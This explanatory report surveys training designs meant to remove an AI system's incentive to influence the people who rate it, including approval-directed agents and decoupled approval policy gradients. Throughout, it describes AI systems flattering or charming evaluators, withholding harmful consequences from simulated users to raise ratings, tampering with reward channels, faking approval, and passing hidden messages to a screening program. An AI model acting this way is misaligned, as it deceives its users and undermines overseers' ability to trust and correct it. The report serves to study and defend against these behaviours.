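# Feedback designs that remove an AI system's incentive to influence its evaluators

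## How training on judgments rewards changing the judge

Developers train many AI systems, including today's chatbots, partly on human judgments. People score the system's outputs, or a model predicts the scores they would give, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This is useful when nobody can specify in advance what a good output looks like. But a score depends on the person giving it as well as on the output, so a system can also score better by changing the person. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is and learns to maximise the satisfaction reported. The assistant may shift its user's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy, or get the user into the habit of giving high ratings.

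Several proposed ways of collecting feedback aim to remove this gain, including approval-directed agents, decoupled approval, counterfactual oracles, and myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). In this report, "evaluator" means the person, group or model whose judgments train the system. Other work uses terms such as overseer, supervisor and rater.

### Reinforcement learning and credit from later rewards

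Reinforcement learning trains a system, or "agent", by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off at random. Over many trials it takes the actions that lead to reward more often, and it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

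Some of the rewards in this example arrive late. Switching the heater on in a room at 60°F earns nothing on that step, because the room is still cold, and the payoff comes several steps afterwards. Training therefore has to pass credit back from later rewards to the earlier actions that helped bring them about. The standard device is the return, a weighted sum of the present reward and everything after it:

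return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines the weight given to later rewards. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes fifteen steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes seventeen. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the optimization is myopic. Under myopic optimization, the thermostat would never learn to heat a room at 60°F, since neither setting of the switch brings a reward on that step. The optimization horizon is the number of steps of later reward for which an action receives credit.

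Training on rewards makes an action more likely if it brings higher rewards, however it raised them. A thermostat trained this way could raise its reward only by changing the temperature of the room. When a person supplies the reward, a system can also raise it by influencing that person.

### Human ratings as the reward

A designer can write a thermostat's reward as a formula, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question about grief or tax law, so developers use human ratings instead. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes three stages. Developers first train a language model to follow questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a "reward model" that predicts those preferences. Finally, they train the language model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's predictions as the reward.

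Systems differ in how far back they credit earlier answers for a later rating. According to Lambert, standard RLHF usually gives earlier answers no credit, because each prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the model writes one response, the reward model scores the whole response, and the episode ends. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes this single-turn training as widely adopted.

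Training over whole conversations, by contrast, can reward a response for its effect on later turns. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a response by simulating the turns that could follow it, so a clarifying question can earn credit for the better answer it makes possible. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) introduces simulated users that rate every turn, and uses those ratings as the reward for training assistants over many turns. Recommender systems already do something similar with real people. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest has deployed rewards that capture users' engagement later in a session. These designs have sensible purposes, but when the later ratings come from someone the earlier answers have influenced, training can also reward flattery in the first turn that makes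 the rating in the fifth more lenient.

### Tampering and reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly but that the designer would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step from multi-step hacks. A single-step hack is complete within one scored action, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief and gets a good rating. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that produce the high return only together.

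Tampering means changing the process that produces the feedback instead of doing the task better. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from gaming a badly written reward, which leaves the reward process unchanged. In the paper's example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid world, and the designer wants diamonds in the goal area. Two tiles hold the numbers that set the rewards for rocks and diamonds. Standing on one of these tiles flips its number between −1 and +1, while visiting the user's tile resets both numbers to the intended values. The numbers start out wrong and reward rocks. The best policy for an ordinary reinforcement learner is to make both numbers +1 and then deliver both rocks and diamonds.

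When the evaluator is human, the scoring standards are in a person's head rather than on a marked tile. Tampering is then harder to define, because good work can also change what people approve of, as when a sound argument persuades them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say explicitly that they do not want systems to prevent such changes. The problem is an objective that rewards the change itself, regardless of the quality of the work that produced it.

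### Ability, incentive and goal

People who worry about manipulative AI often conflate three things: the system's ability to predict and shift what an evaluator will think, the incentive created by its training objective, and the goal, if any, that the trained system acquires. The objective creates an incentive to influence the evaluator when it gives more reward to behaviour that changes the evaluator's scores, regardless of the quality of the work.

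Each can occur without the others. A very persuasive language model trained only on arithmetic problems, with a program checking the answers, has the ability to influence people but no incentive to use it. A crude recommender rewarded for later clicks has the incentive but perhaps not the ability. Weak ability is little reassurance, though, because incentives that cause no tampering in current systems may cause it in more capable ones, as Uesato and colleagues point out.

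Krueger and colleagues further distinguish incentives that are present from incentives that a learner pursues. An incentive is present whenever a behaviour would raise performance, and a learner pursues it only if it ends up behaving that way. Limited capacity, scarce data or chance can prevent that. The training algorithm can also hide an incentive. For example, a news recommender would score better if it drove away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, but a myopic algorithm that gets no information about how its choices affect who comes back will not, in general, learn to do so.

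High reward in training does not establish what goals a system represents or pursues. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that successive versions of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, increasingly sided with what they believed the grader rewarded.

The four designs act on the training incentive. They don't change a system's abilities or guarantee what its goals will be. Farquhar and colleagues state, for example, that MONA removes the incentive reinforcement learning creates for multi-step hacks, but that a model could still carry out such hacks for other reasons.

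### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Researchers draw a causal influence diagram to find out whether an objective contains an incentive of this kind. The diagram is a graph whose nodes are squares for the agent's decisions, circles for chance events and other facts about the world, and diamonds for the rewards. Solid arrows run from causes to effects. Dotted arrows run into a decision and show what the agent knows when it makes the decision. The arrows never form a loop.

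*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over a variable if changing its decision could change its expected reward through that variable alone. The paper proves that a diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive if and only if a directed path, following the arrows, runs from the decision through the variable to a reward. In the paper's example, a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. One path runs from the posts to the user's opinions and on to the clicks, so the recommender may gain by influencing those opinions.

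The same kind of diagram can represent an evaluator. Suppose a system answers two questions in turn for one person, who scores each answer. The first answer is a square. One arrow runs from it to a diamond, the first score, and another to a circle, the evaluator's state after reading the answer, which includes mood, trust, beliefs and standards. An arrow runs from that circle to the second score, because the evaluator's state affects how they score the second answer. The path first answer → evaluator's state → second score therefore satisfies the test.

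Without such a path, the incentive cannot exist, whatever numbers are assigned to the diagram. A path makes the incentive possible, but the actual effect along the arrows may be zero, and the diagram doesn't show its size. The paper on reward tampering therefore uses diagrams only to rule incentives out. Working out whether influencing the evaluators benefits the system on balance requires numbers.

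### The adviser

Suppose an AI system advises a person who also evaluates its answers. A plain answer deserves and gets a score of 6. A charming answer deserves and gets a 4, but it raises every later score by 5. If the person asks two questions, there are four possible sequences of plain and charming answers.

| First answer | Second answer | First score | Second score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
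| Plain | Plain | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Plain | Charming | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Charming | Plain | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Charming | Charming | 4 | 9 | 13 |

A charming answer followed by a plain one earns 15 points, while two plain answers earn 12. Ordinary training credits the first answer with both scores, so it favours charm at the first question. The second answer is the same plain answer in both sequences, and its score rises from 6 to 11 only because the evaluator has changed. By the evaluator's original standards, the sequence that starts with charm is worth 10, two points less than two plain answers.

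The totals above use no discounting. With a discount factor γ, charm lowers the score by 2 points immediately and raises it by 5γ one question later, so it gives a higher total whenever γ exceeds 0.4. The advantage grows in longer conversations, and over ten questions without discounting, a single charming opening loses 2 points and gains 45.

The same figures meet the formal definition of a control incentive. If the charming first answer keeps its score of 4 but the evaluator's state is set to what a plain answer would have left, the total falls from 15 to 10, so there is an incentive to control that state. The incentive would exist even if charm raised later scores by only 1. Training would then favour plain answers, because a charming answer followed by a plain one would earn 11, while plain answers throughout would earn 12. But an adviser that could lift the evaluator's state without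 lowering its own first score would still gain a point. A control incentive therefore shows that controlling a variable could raise the total score, but training favours the available means of control only if they add more to the score than they take away.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar trade. In its example, showing conspiracy theories to a user named Bob scores −100 at first, because he dislikes them, and +100 a step once he has become a believer, so the influence produces a net gain from the third step onward. The paper also proves a general result for a simple class of cases, in which the person has two possible states, the system can move them irreversibly from one to the other, and each score comes from the person as they are at that moment. If the average score attainable after the move exceeds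 the best average attainable without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the move. This is because, as in the adviser's figures, the loss occurs once and the gain recurs at every later step.

Actual training can find such a path. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on feedback from simulated users. In one set-up, the user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. A user who goes ahead has a good experience, which can raise the ratings they give in the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and the share of users who went ahead rose greatly, even though the model had already been through safety training and the method explored only by randomly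 sampling its answers. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. The link from harmful act to higher rating was built into the simulation, so the result is good evidence that training exploits such a link but weak evidence about how often it exists with real users.

### When the rise comes at once

In a harder variant of the example, charm affects the evaluator while they are still reading. The rise of 5 then applies to the charming answer itself, which scores 9 instead of 4 and beats the plain answer's 6 on the first question alone, whatever the discount factor. The path in the diagram is now shorter, running from the answer through the evaluator's state to the score for that same answer, so the multi-step hack has become a single-step hack. If an answer gets no credit for later scores, the plain answer wins in the original example, 6 to 4, but the charming answer still wins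 in this one, 9 to 6.

The nearest real case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings likely amplified the shift towards flattery because they sometimes favour agreeable responses. It began withdrawing the update within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

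Using a longer horizon discourages some kinds of influence and encourages others. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait wins only at the shortest horizon, because readers grow disillusioned and give lower scores later. Converting Bob, by contrast, wins only at longer horizons. Later ratings still come from people the system has been talking to, so weighting them heavily penalises influence that wears off but can reward influence that lasts.

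The four designs break these paths at different points. Approval-directed agents choose each action by the rating the evaluator would give it before seeing its consequences, which cuts the link from the action's actual consequences to the score that selects it. Decoupled approval trains on the score of a separately drawn action, which cuts the link from the action taken to the score that reinforces it. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so a rewarded answer has no link to the evaluator's state. MONA includes the evaluator's foresight in each immediate score and cuts the link that carries credit from later scores back to earlier actions.

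## Approval-directed agents: choosing the action the evaluator would rate highest

An adviser trained on the sum of its scores can gain by charming its evaluator, because the sum includes ratings given after the charm has worked. In *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano (2014) proposed choosing actions without such a sum. He calls the agent Arthur and its human evaluator Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur usually acts on this estimate alone, without an actual rating from Hugh.

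Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sketches what the code might look like given a system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. For each possible action, the program would compute the expected rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh, the human evaluator, would give it if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. It would then take the action with the highest expected rating.

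### Rating actions instead of outcomes

The usual alternative is a goal-directed agent, which has a description of the outcomes its designers want and picks the action that best brings them about. In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the move most likely to win, even if Hugh would think it a blunder, while Arthur plays the move Hugh would favour after long thought. Christiano later called agents of this general kind "act-based". *Act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* explains the term with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win, and its short-term preference is the move its network suggests at a glance. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after searching through many continuations. Approval-direction also aims for the move chosen on reflection, but it uses Hugh's reflection rather than the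 agent's.

In a follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that actions are much easier to judge than outcomes. Judging a whole future, which may span billions of years, would require Hugh to learn more than humanity yet knows and become a very different person. He can judge an action well enough to guide an AI system if he knows just what the system knows. Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes and the system's evidence favours box A. Hugh, with the same evidence and at least as much time to think, would also favour box A, so the system makes the same choice whether it predicts his rating or the diamond's location. This holds even if years of further study would have shown the diamond to be in box B. However, it is hard for Hugh to know what the system knows when it knows far more than he does, and much of Christiano's later work on the proposal concerns how he could.

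### The argument for the rule

If Arthur is the adviser, it gives the plain first answer, which Hugh rates higher than the charming one. Arthur does not add up ratings across questions, so charm's effect on later scores does not influence its choice.

Arthur can still act sensibly over the long term, because Hugh should rate an action higher if he expects it to turn out better. The foresight comes from Hugh, and if he realises that a charming answer would soften his later judgment, he can rate it lower. An agent ordered to switch off will likewise do so if its user would rate that higher, even if it calculates that it could serve its users better by staying on. The argument depends on Hugh recognising manipulation when he considers it and disapproving of it, since Arthur will flatter him if he would approve of flattery.

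Christiano also expects mistakes in the set-up to do limited harm. If Hugh, the evaluator, were apathetic and rated proposals superficially, Arthur, the agent, would do sloppy work, and people would soon notice unless Hugh had approved of actions that hid it. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to conceal the error, since anyone who found it would change the goal. Even a crude model of Hugh should predict that he disapproves of actions that take control away from him. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a system might instead learn that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and predict approval for something irreversible. Christiano replied that this would obviously be a bad prediction of a human being. They disagree about whether a machine would reliably avoid an error that is obvious to people. Taking the top-rated action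 makes such errors more dangerous, because searching for the highest predicted rating favours actions whose predicted ratings are too high.

Under this rule, Arthur also takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of his decisions. Arthur never chooses a brilliant answer that Hugh would mistake for a bad one. Christiano gives several reasons why the arrangement could still be worthwhile. Since the ratings are mostly hypothetical, one Hugh can oversee many agents, and the imagined Hugh can think for longer than would be practical in reality, with powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Hugh can also judge smaller decisions. If he rates a chess program's choices about which lines to explore, instead of its final moves, the program can make billions of choices that each meet his considered standard, and so play far better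 than he does.

Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by penalising the risk itself, or by making his ratings reflect how much is at stake. If he rates waiting at a sound bridge 0.995 instead of 0, waiting has an expected rating of about 0.995, compared with 0.99 for driving, so Arthur waits.

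### Learning Hugh's ratings from examples

In a harder case, without the English-language oracle in Christiano's sketch, Arthur has to learn what "Hugh's approval" means from examples. It keeps a statistical model of its observations and of approval_T(a), the rating of action a at time T. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected approval_T(a) and records what it observes next. Hugh can rate any action at any step, including actions Arthur did not take, and Arthur updates its model.

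Christiano compared this agent, Arthur, with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its total future reward. A sufficiently clever version of either would work out that the rating is whatever Hugh, the evaluator, types in. Christiano wrote that AIXI would then try to control what Hugh types, while Arthur would not try to manipulate Hugh's judgments. A reader objected that Arthur looked just like an AIXI that cares about only one step of reward, and that such an agent would still manipulate Hugh if it could do so in a single step.

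Christiano replied that an action can affect its rating both by being the action that Hugh rates and by changing Hugh. This distinction matters in the variant of the adviser example where charm works at once. There, charm raises every rating by 5, so there are four possible ratings.

| Answer | Rating from an uncharmed evaluator | Rating from a charmed evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 11 |
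| Charming | 4 | 9 |

An agent that maximises its next reward expects a 6 from an uncharmed evaluator if it gives the plain answer and a 9 from a charmed one if it gives the charming answer, so it chooses the charming answer. Arthur instead makes a single estimate, p, of the probability that the evaluator will be charmed when entering the ratings, and uses it for both answers. The plain answer's expected approval is 6(1 − p) + 11p, or 6 + 5p. The charming answer's is 4(1 − p) + 9p, or 4 + 5p. The plain answer's expected approval is 2 points higher for any value of p, so Arthur chooses it.

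This protection fails if influence changes the order of the ratings. Suppose a charmed evaluator gives 9 to a charming answer and 6 to a plain one. The charming answer then wins whenever p exceeds 0.4. Arthur gives the charming answer if it expects the evaluator to be charmed and the plain answer if it expects the opposite, and either answer makes the expectation true. Christiano conceded that the rule does not settle which of these happens. An outsider who might gain access to the ratings could exploit this circularity by planning to enter high scores for the actions that would give them access. Arthur might act on those scores as soon as it expected them. Christiano called the learning version promising but said he would not want to use it where the stakes were high.

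*Approval-directed bootstrapping* defines an action's rating as what Hugh, the evaluator, would say if Arthur, the AI system, asked him about the action instead of taking it. This removes part of the incentive to influence Hugh, because he judges a charming answer without Arthur having used it on him. However, he still has to read the answer, so it may still charm him. Decoupled approval, a later design, draws the action to be scored independently of the action taken.

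### A protocol for training such an agent

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano turned the idea into a training procedure that uses two learning algorithms, A and B, and a human operator in Hugh's role.

1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability the system simply takes it, and nobody scores it.
2. In the remaining 1% of cases, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action and B receives 0.
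3. If B challenges, the system asks the operator to judge both the proposal and the challenge.
4. The operator can call on any number of assistants. Each assistant is another agent running this same procedure, except that B gets a chance to challenge every one of its proposals.
5. The operator gives A +1 or −1 depending on whether the proposal seems good, and B +1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
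6. The system takes no action and asks A for a new proposal.

A is trained only on rounds that the operator scores, so it learns to propose whatever would score best if the operator reviewed it. Because A makes each proposal before the random draw, it applies what it has learned to the 99% of actions that nobody sees as well. The operator also scores a challenged proposal without the system having carried it out, so a charming answer cannot have influenced the user, though it may influence the operator who reads it.

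The assistants are meant to raise the limit on quality. A person who takes a long time over each decision can oversee an agent slightly more capable than they are, and that agent can then help them oversee an even more capable one. In the bootstrapping essay, Hugh consults Arthur while rating Arthur's proposals, and he also oversees the Arthur he consults, with further help from Arthur. In practice, this would unfold over time rather than regress endlessly, as Arthur learned from Hugh's ratings and became a more useful assistant. Christiano developed the idea into iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which a person works with copies of the current system to make better judgments than either could alone. A faster system is then trained to reproduce those judgments and assists in the next round.

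For the protocol to work, A must be able to explain its proposals nearly as well as it can choose them. The operator and her assistants must be able to tell from an explanation whether an action is right, and A must not be able to earn a good score by corrupting the evaluation. Christiano thought the explanations alone would be hard to achieve. Training a system to fly a drone, for instance, is much easier than training one to explain to a person why a particular motor command was correct. He had also once included a less capable program to screen everything A and B produced as a safeguard. He removed it after realising that A and B might pass messages to the screening program, and remarked that this might be a bad sign. He said programmers could write the code immediately, but that it would perform worse than the best existing methods in most domains.

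### Actions whose descriptions win Hugh over

In one thought experiment, a program shows an exact simulation of the evaluator a description of every possible action and picks the one he rates highest on a dial. One of those descriptions may hypnotise or mislead him into turning the dial to its maximum, and the program will then choose that action. Christiano acknowledges the problem in *Abstract approval-direction*. He writes that when people supply the ratings, the incentive to manipulate them operates only when someone views an action, not when the system carries it out. But training may then favour actions that distort the judgment of whoever views them, and some researchers consider this fatal to the proposal. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a collection of sceptical arguments and replies, IssaRice states the broader objection that an approval-directed agent still maximises approval,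 so it may have the same reasons for trickery as any goal-directed agent.

One of Christiano's replies is that if the program searches over single actions, a long campaign to brainwash Hugh can go ahead only if he would approve of each step. How well this protects Hugh depends on the size of a step. An agent that outputs one bit at a time cannot fit a misleading argument into a single action, but Hugh can hardly rate a bit without knowing the plan it belongs to. For an adviser that writes whole answers, one action is several paragraphs long, which is enough to mislead a reader. IssaRice notes that Christiano sometimes treats something as large as "help me stay in control" as one action.

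Another reply is to make the evaluator stronger than the search. In the protocol, B earns its payoff by challenging bad proposals, and the assistants help the operator look for faults. B or an assistant could rebut a false claim, but this does not work against a threat to the operator, or an attack on her computer that registers approval before she consults anyone. Christiano treats such attacks as unrecoverable and says it is unclear how well the protocol would work once the systems are significantly more intelligent than their users. A weak search does not guarantee safety either, because if it runs long enough it will still find an action that Hugh misjudges.

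Christiano's most ambitious reply applies approval to Arthur's reasoning as well as its actions. Arthur could make every internal decision, such as which calculation to run next, to maximize Hugh's considered rating of its final action. Searching for software flaws that would let it fake Hugh's approval could then be worthwhile. Alternatively, Arthur could make each internal decision by choosing the option Hugh would rate as the best step. Hugh would give the search for flaws a low rating, so Arthur would not run it.

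Critics replied that this only moves the errors down a level, since Hugh can misjudge steps of reasoning as easily as actions. They also asked where the ratings stop, because working out what Hugh would approve of also takes many steps. Christiano answered that at the lowest level any program, including a goal-directed agent, moves data simply because it is executing its next instruction. He also raises a more practical difficulty with training. The standard methods adjust a network's weights according to how well its outputs score, so they reward reasoning for the outputs it leads to, whether or not Hugh would approve of the reasoning. He left open whether feedback could shape the internal steps directly. Unless it can, approval of Arthur's actions offers little assurance about how Arthur arrived at them.

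### Christiano's doubts and his change of mind

In the list of concerns that ends the 2014 essay, Christiano was cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents could be about as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful evaluator, and that people could define them by examples. He thought the more important question was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. Some sceptics in IssaRice's collection doubt that this is possible, because the best way to predict a person who pursues goals may be to run something that also pursues goals, and that system might eventually pursue its own.

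Christiano also worried that an imagined Hugh who reflected for a very long time might stop caring about the real world or conclude that he was living in a simulation. He therefore preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. A mistaken definition of Hugh could also pick out the wrong evaluator, who would have reason to approve only actions that looked reasonable to the real Hugh, since otherwise Hugh would find the mistake and fix it. Christiano thought this unlikely because a mistaken definition would probably not describe another intelligent being.

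Christiano at first thought that black-box search, in which developers try out many candidate agents and keep those that behave well without controlling how they work inside, probably could not produce approval-directed agents. He argued that data on approval would be scarce and that the surviving agents might well pursue whatever measure the search had used. They might also behave differently outside the tests, much as humans do not reliably maximise the reproductive success for which evolution selected them. He later withdrew this conclusion in an added note, having come to think that people could probably build approval-directed agents with powerful black-box search or with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. He made it a priority either to handle this case or to find out exactly what the obstacles were.

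In another note, he describes the resulting systems as closest to the learning-from-examples version. This made the proposal much more relevant to AI as companies build it, but it also meant relying on the version he had trusted least. The withdrawal does not refute his earlier reasons, and he had said that scarce data and the gap between tests and later behaviour were problems for goal-directed agents too.

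### The case without amplification

Many people who find approval-direction attractive doubt that amplification can supply a strong enough evaluator. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) tries to separate approval-direction from amplification. He starts from a comparison that the researcher Abram Demski made in 2018. An agent built to maximise the output of a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, may edit the formula to give higher scores. Its designers can prevent this by having it judge every plan with the current formula, which gives a low score to the plan of editing it. In the same way, an agent built to maximise a person's evaluation may brainwash the person, but that plan scores badly if the person judges it beforehand.

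Byrnes raises two difficulties, both from Demski. A capable agent might consider billions or trillions of plans, in terms that no person could read, so it would need a learned substitute for the human evaluator, and the substitute's ratings might differ from the person's. The substitute would also be limited by what the person knows. If the agent were inventing new nanotechnology, the person would have no idea whether a proposed experiment was sensible. This is the same limit on quality that Christiano describes, but here there is no amplification to raise it.

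Byrnes offers human pride as evidence that the idea can work in a mind. Suppose Alex admires someone who prizes honesty. Alex might win that person's approval by faking honesty. But while considering the plan, Alex imagines the person being appalled by it, and this counts against going through with it. Byrnes attributes the effect to Approval Reward, a hypothesised part of the brain's innate reward system. If he is right, evaluation by an imagined person is compatible with general intelligence. The example does not show that such evaluation is reliable, since Byrnes accepts that other motives can outweigh it. One reader also asked what would correct Alex if the imagined person's approval drifted away from what is good.

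Byrnes presents no plan for building such a system and says he does not know whether the human example leads to one. He wrote in the discussion of an earlier post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, that he was strongly concerned that Approval Reward would not work in artificial general intelligence, though he had no proof that it couldn't.

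## Decoupled approval: scoring an action other than the one taken

An approval-directed agent that learns from examples needs ratings, and its own actions may already have influenced the person who gives them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what an agent can learn from feedback like this. It distinguishes the true reward of a state from the reward the agent observes there, and uses a "corruption function" to map the true reward to the observed one. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is.

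Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval for this problem. The system draws two actions from its policy, takes one of them, and receives a score for the other.

### What an agent can learn from corrupt feedback

If rewards can be corrupted in arbitrary ways, no agent can learn reliably. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing every possible world with a mirror image. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and in one world the true reward is 0.1 for showering and 0.8 for baking a cake. In the mirror world the true rewards are 0.9 and 0.2, but a different corruption function produces the same observations. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1 at every step, and it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other. The paper measures failure by regret, the shortfall from an agent that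 knows the true rewards, and shows that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

Limiting the corruption does not solve the problem by itself. An agent may know that only a few states are corrupt and treat each observed reward purely as evidence about the true one, yet still settle in a corrupt state and earn close to the least possible true reward. Everitt and colleagues call a corrupt state "self-aggrandising" if its observed reward is much higher than its true reward. The agent cannot detect this error from other states, because it observes each state's reward only while it is in that state.

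Their remedy is decoupled feedback, which gives the agent information about states other than the current one. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. In both states, it is told that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. This must be true, because at least one of the states is not corrupt. An ordinary learner observes only a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second. Either observation could be wrong, but not both, so the true rewards could be 0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 1.

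More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn the true reward of every state as long as it can get feedback about each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q sources, the majority must be right. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

This theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when the feedback arrives, not on which state the feedback is about. Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption natural for faulty sensors but less suitable for a person who makes systematic mistakes. Decoupled approval relies on a similar assumption.

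### A decision process with corrupt feedback

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) sets out the formal model behind decoupled approval, the corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. Each step runs as follows:

1. The system observes the state s, takes an action a, and submits a query k to the evaluator. In decoupled approval, the query is also an action.
2. The evaluator's true feedback is δ(s, k), their approval of action k in state s.
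3. The environment moves to a new state s′, which depends on the action taken.
4. The system receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function.

For a personal assistant, the state includes the user's state of mind. The true feedback follows the preferences the user would have had before any manipulation, and the corruption is the difference between those preferences and what the user reports. The model also contains a true reward that measures how well the system does its task. The system never receives this reward and cannot alter it. Standard simulators use the same number to train an agent and to judge it, so an agent in them cannot corrupt its training reward without also changing the measure of its performance.

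Approval is meant to account for an action's long-term consequences, so the system maximises only its next score, with a discount factor of 0. The proofs assume that the evaluator knows the environment well enough that always taking the most approved action earns the highest total reward. MONA later combined short-sighted training with far-sighted scores in the same way, but without drawing a second action to score.

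The key assumption concerns the form of the corruption:

c(s′, k, d) = d + c_s′

Here d is the true feedback and c_s′ is an amount that depends only on the new state. The system's action may lead to a state that inflates the score by any amount, as long as the amount is the same for every query. A button that adds points to whatever score arrives next would fit this description, as would the variant of the adviser example in which charm works at once and a charmed evaluator adds 5 to every score.

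Ordinary approval training fails even with corruption this simple, because it scores the action the system has just taken. The score is δ(s, a) + c_s′, and the action influences both terms, which is why the charming answer scores 9 and the plain answer scores 6. A large enough bonus can outweigh any disapproval of the action that produces it.

### The policy-gradient algorithm

Christiano's review protocol avoids this by having the operator score proposals that nobody has carried out. But if the evaluator had to score every action in advance, the system could act only as fast as the evaluator could judge. Decoupled approval aims for the same protection while letting the evaluator give feedback after the system has acted.

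The first version, decoupled approval policy gradients (DA-PG), changes one line of a standard algorithm. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The policy π has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and π(k | s) is the probability that it picks action k in state s. After setting initial parameters, the system repeats these steps:

1. Observe the current state s.
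2. Draw an action a from the policy, and independently draw a query action k from the same policy.
3. Take action a, which leads to the new state s′.
4. Receive the possibly corrupt approval d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)) for the query action.
5. Update the parameters: θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s).

In the last step, α is the learning rate, and the score function, ∇ log π(k | s), gives the direction of parameter change that makes k more likely. A high approval score for k therefore produces a large step towards choosing k. If the second step drew a single action to both take and score, so that k = a, the procedure would be ordinary policy-gradient training on approval.

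To see why the corruption drops out, replace d̃ with δ(s, k) + c_s′. The average update, leaving aside the learning rate, is then the sum of two terms:

E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′ ∇ log π(k | s)]

The first term is the update the system would make on average if its feedback were never corrupt. The second is the effect of the corruption. In it, c_s′ depends on the action taken, while ∇ log π(k | s) depends on the query action. The system draws the two independently, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages:

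E[c_s′] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The second factor is always zero. Averaging over queries weights each one by its probability, and π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) equals ∇π(k | s), the change in that query's probability. These changes sum to zero over all possible queries because the probabilities always sum to 1. The corruption term is therefore zero, however large the bonus. If a single draw is used as both the action and the query, the proof fails at the step that separates the two averages, because the action that brings the bonus is also the action that training reinforces.

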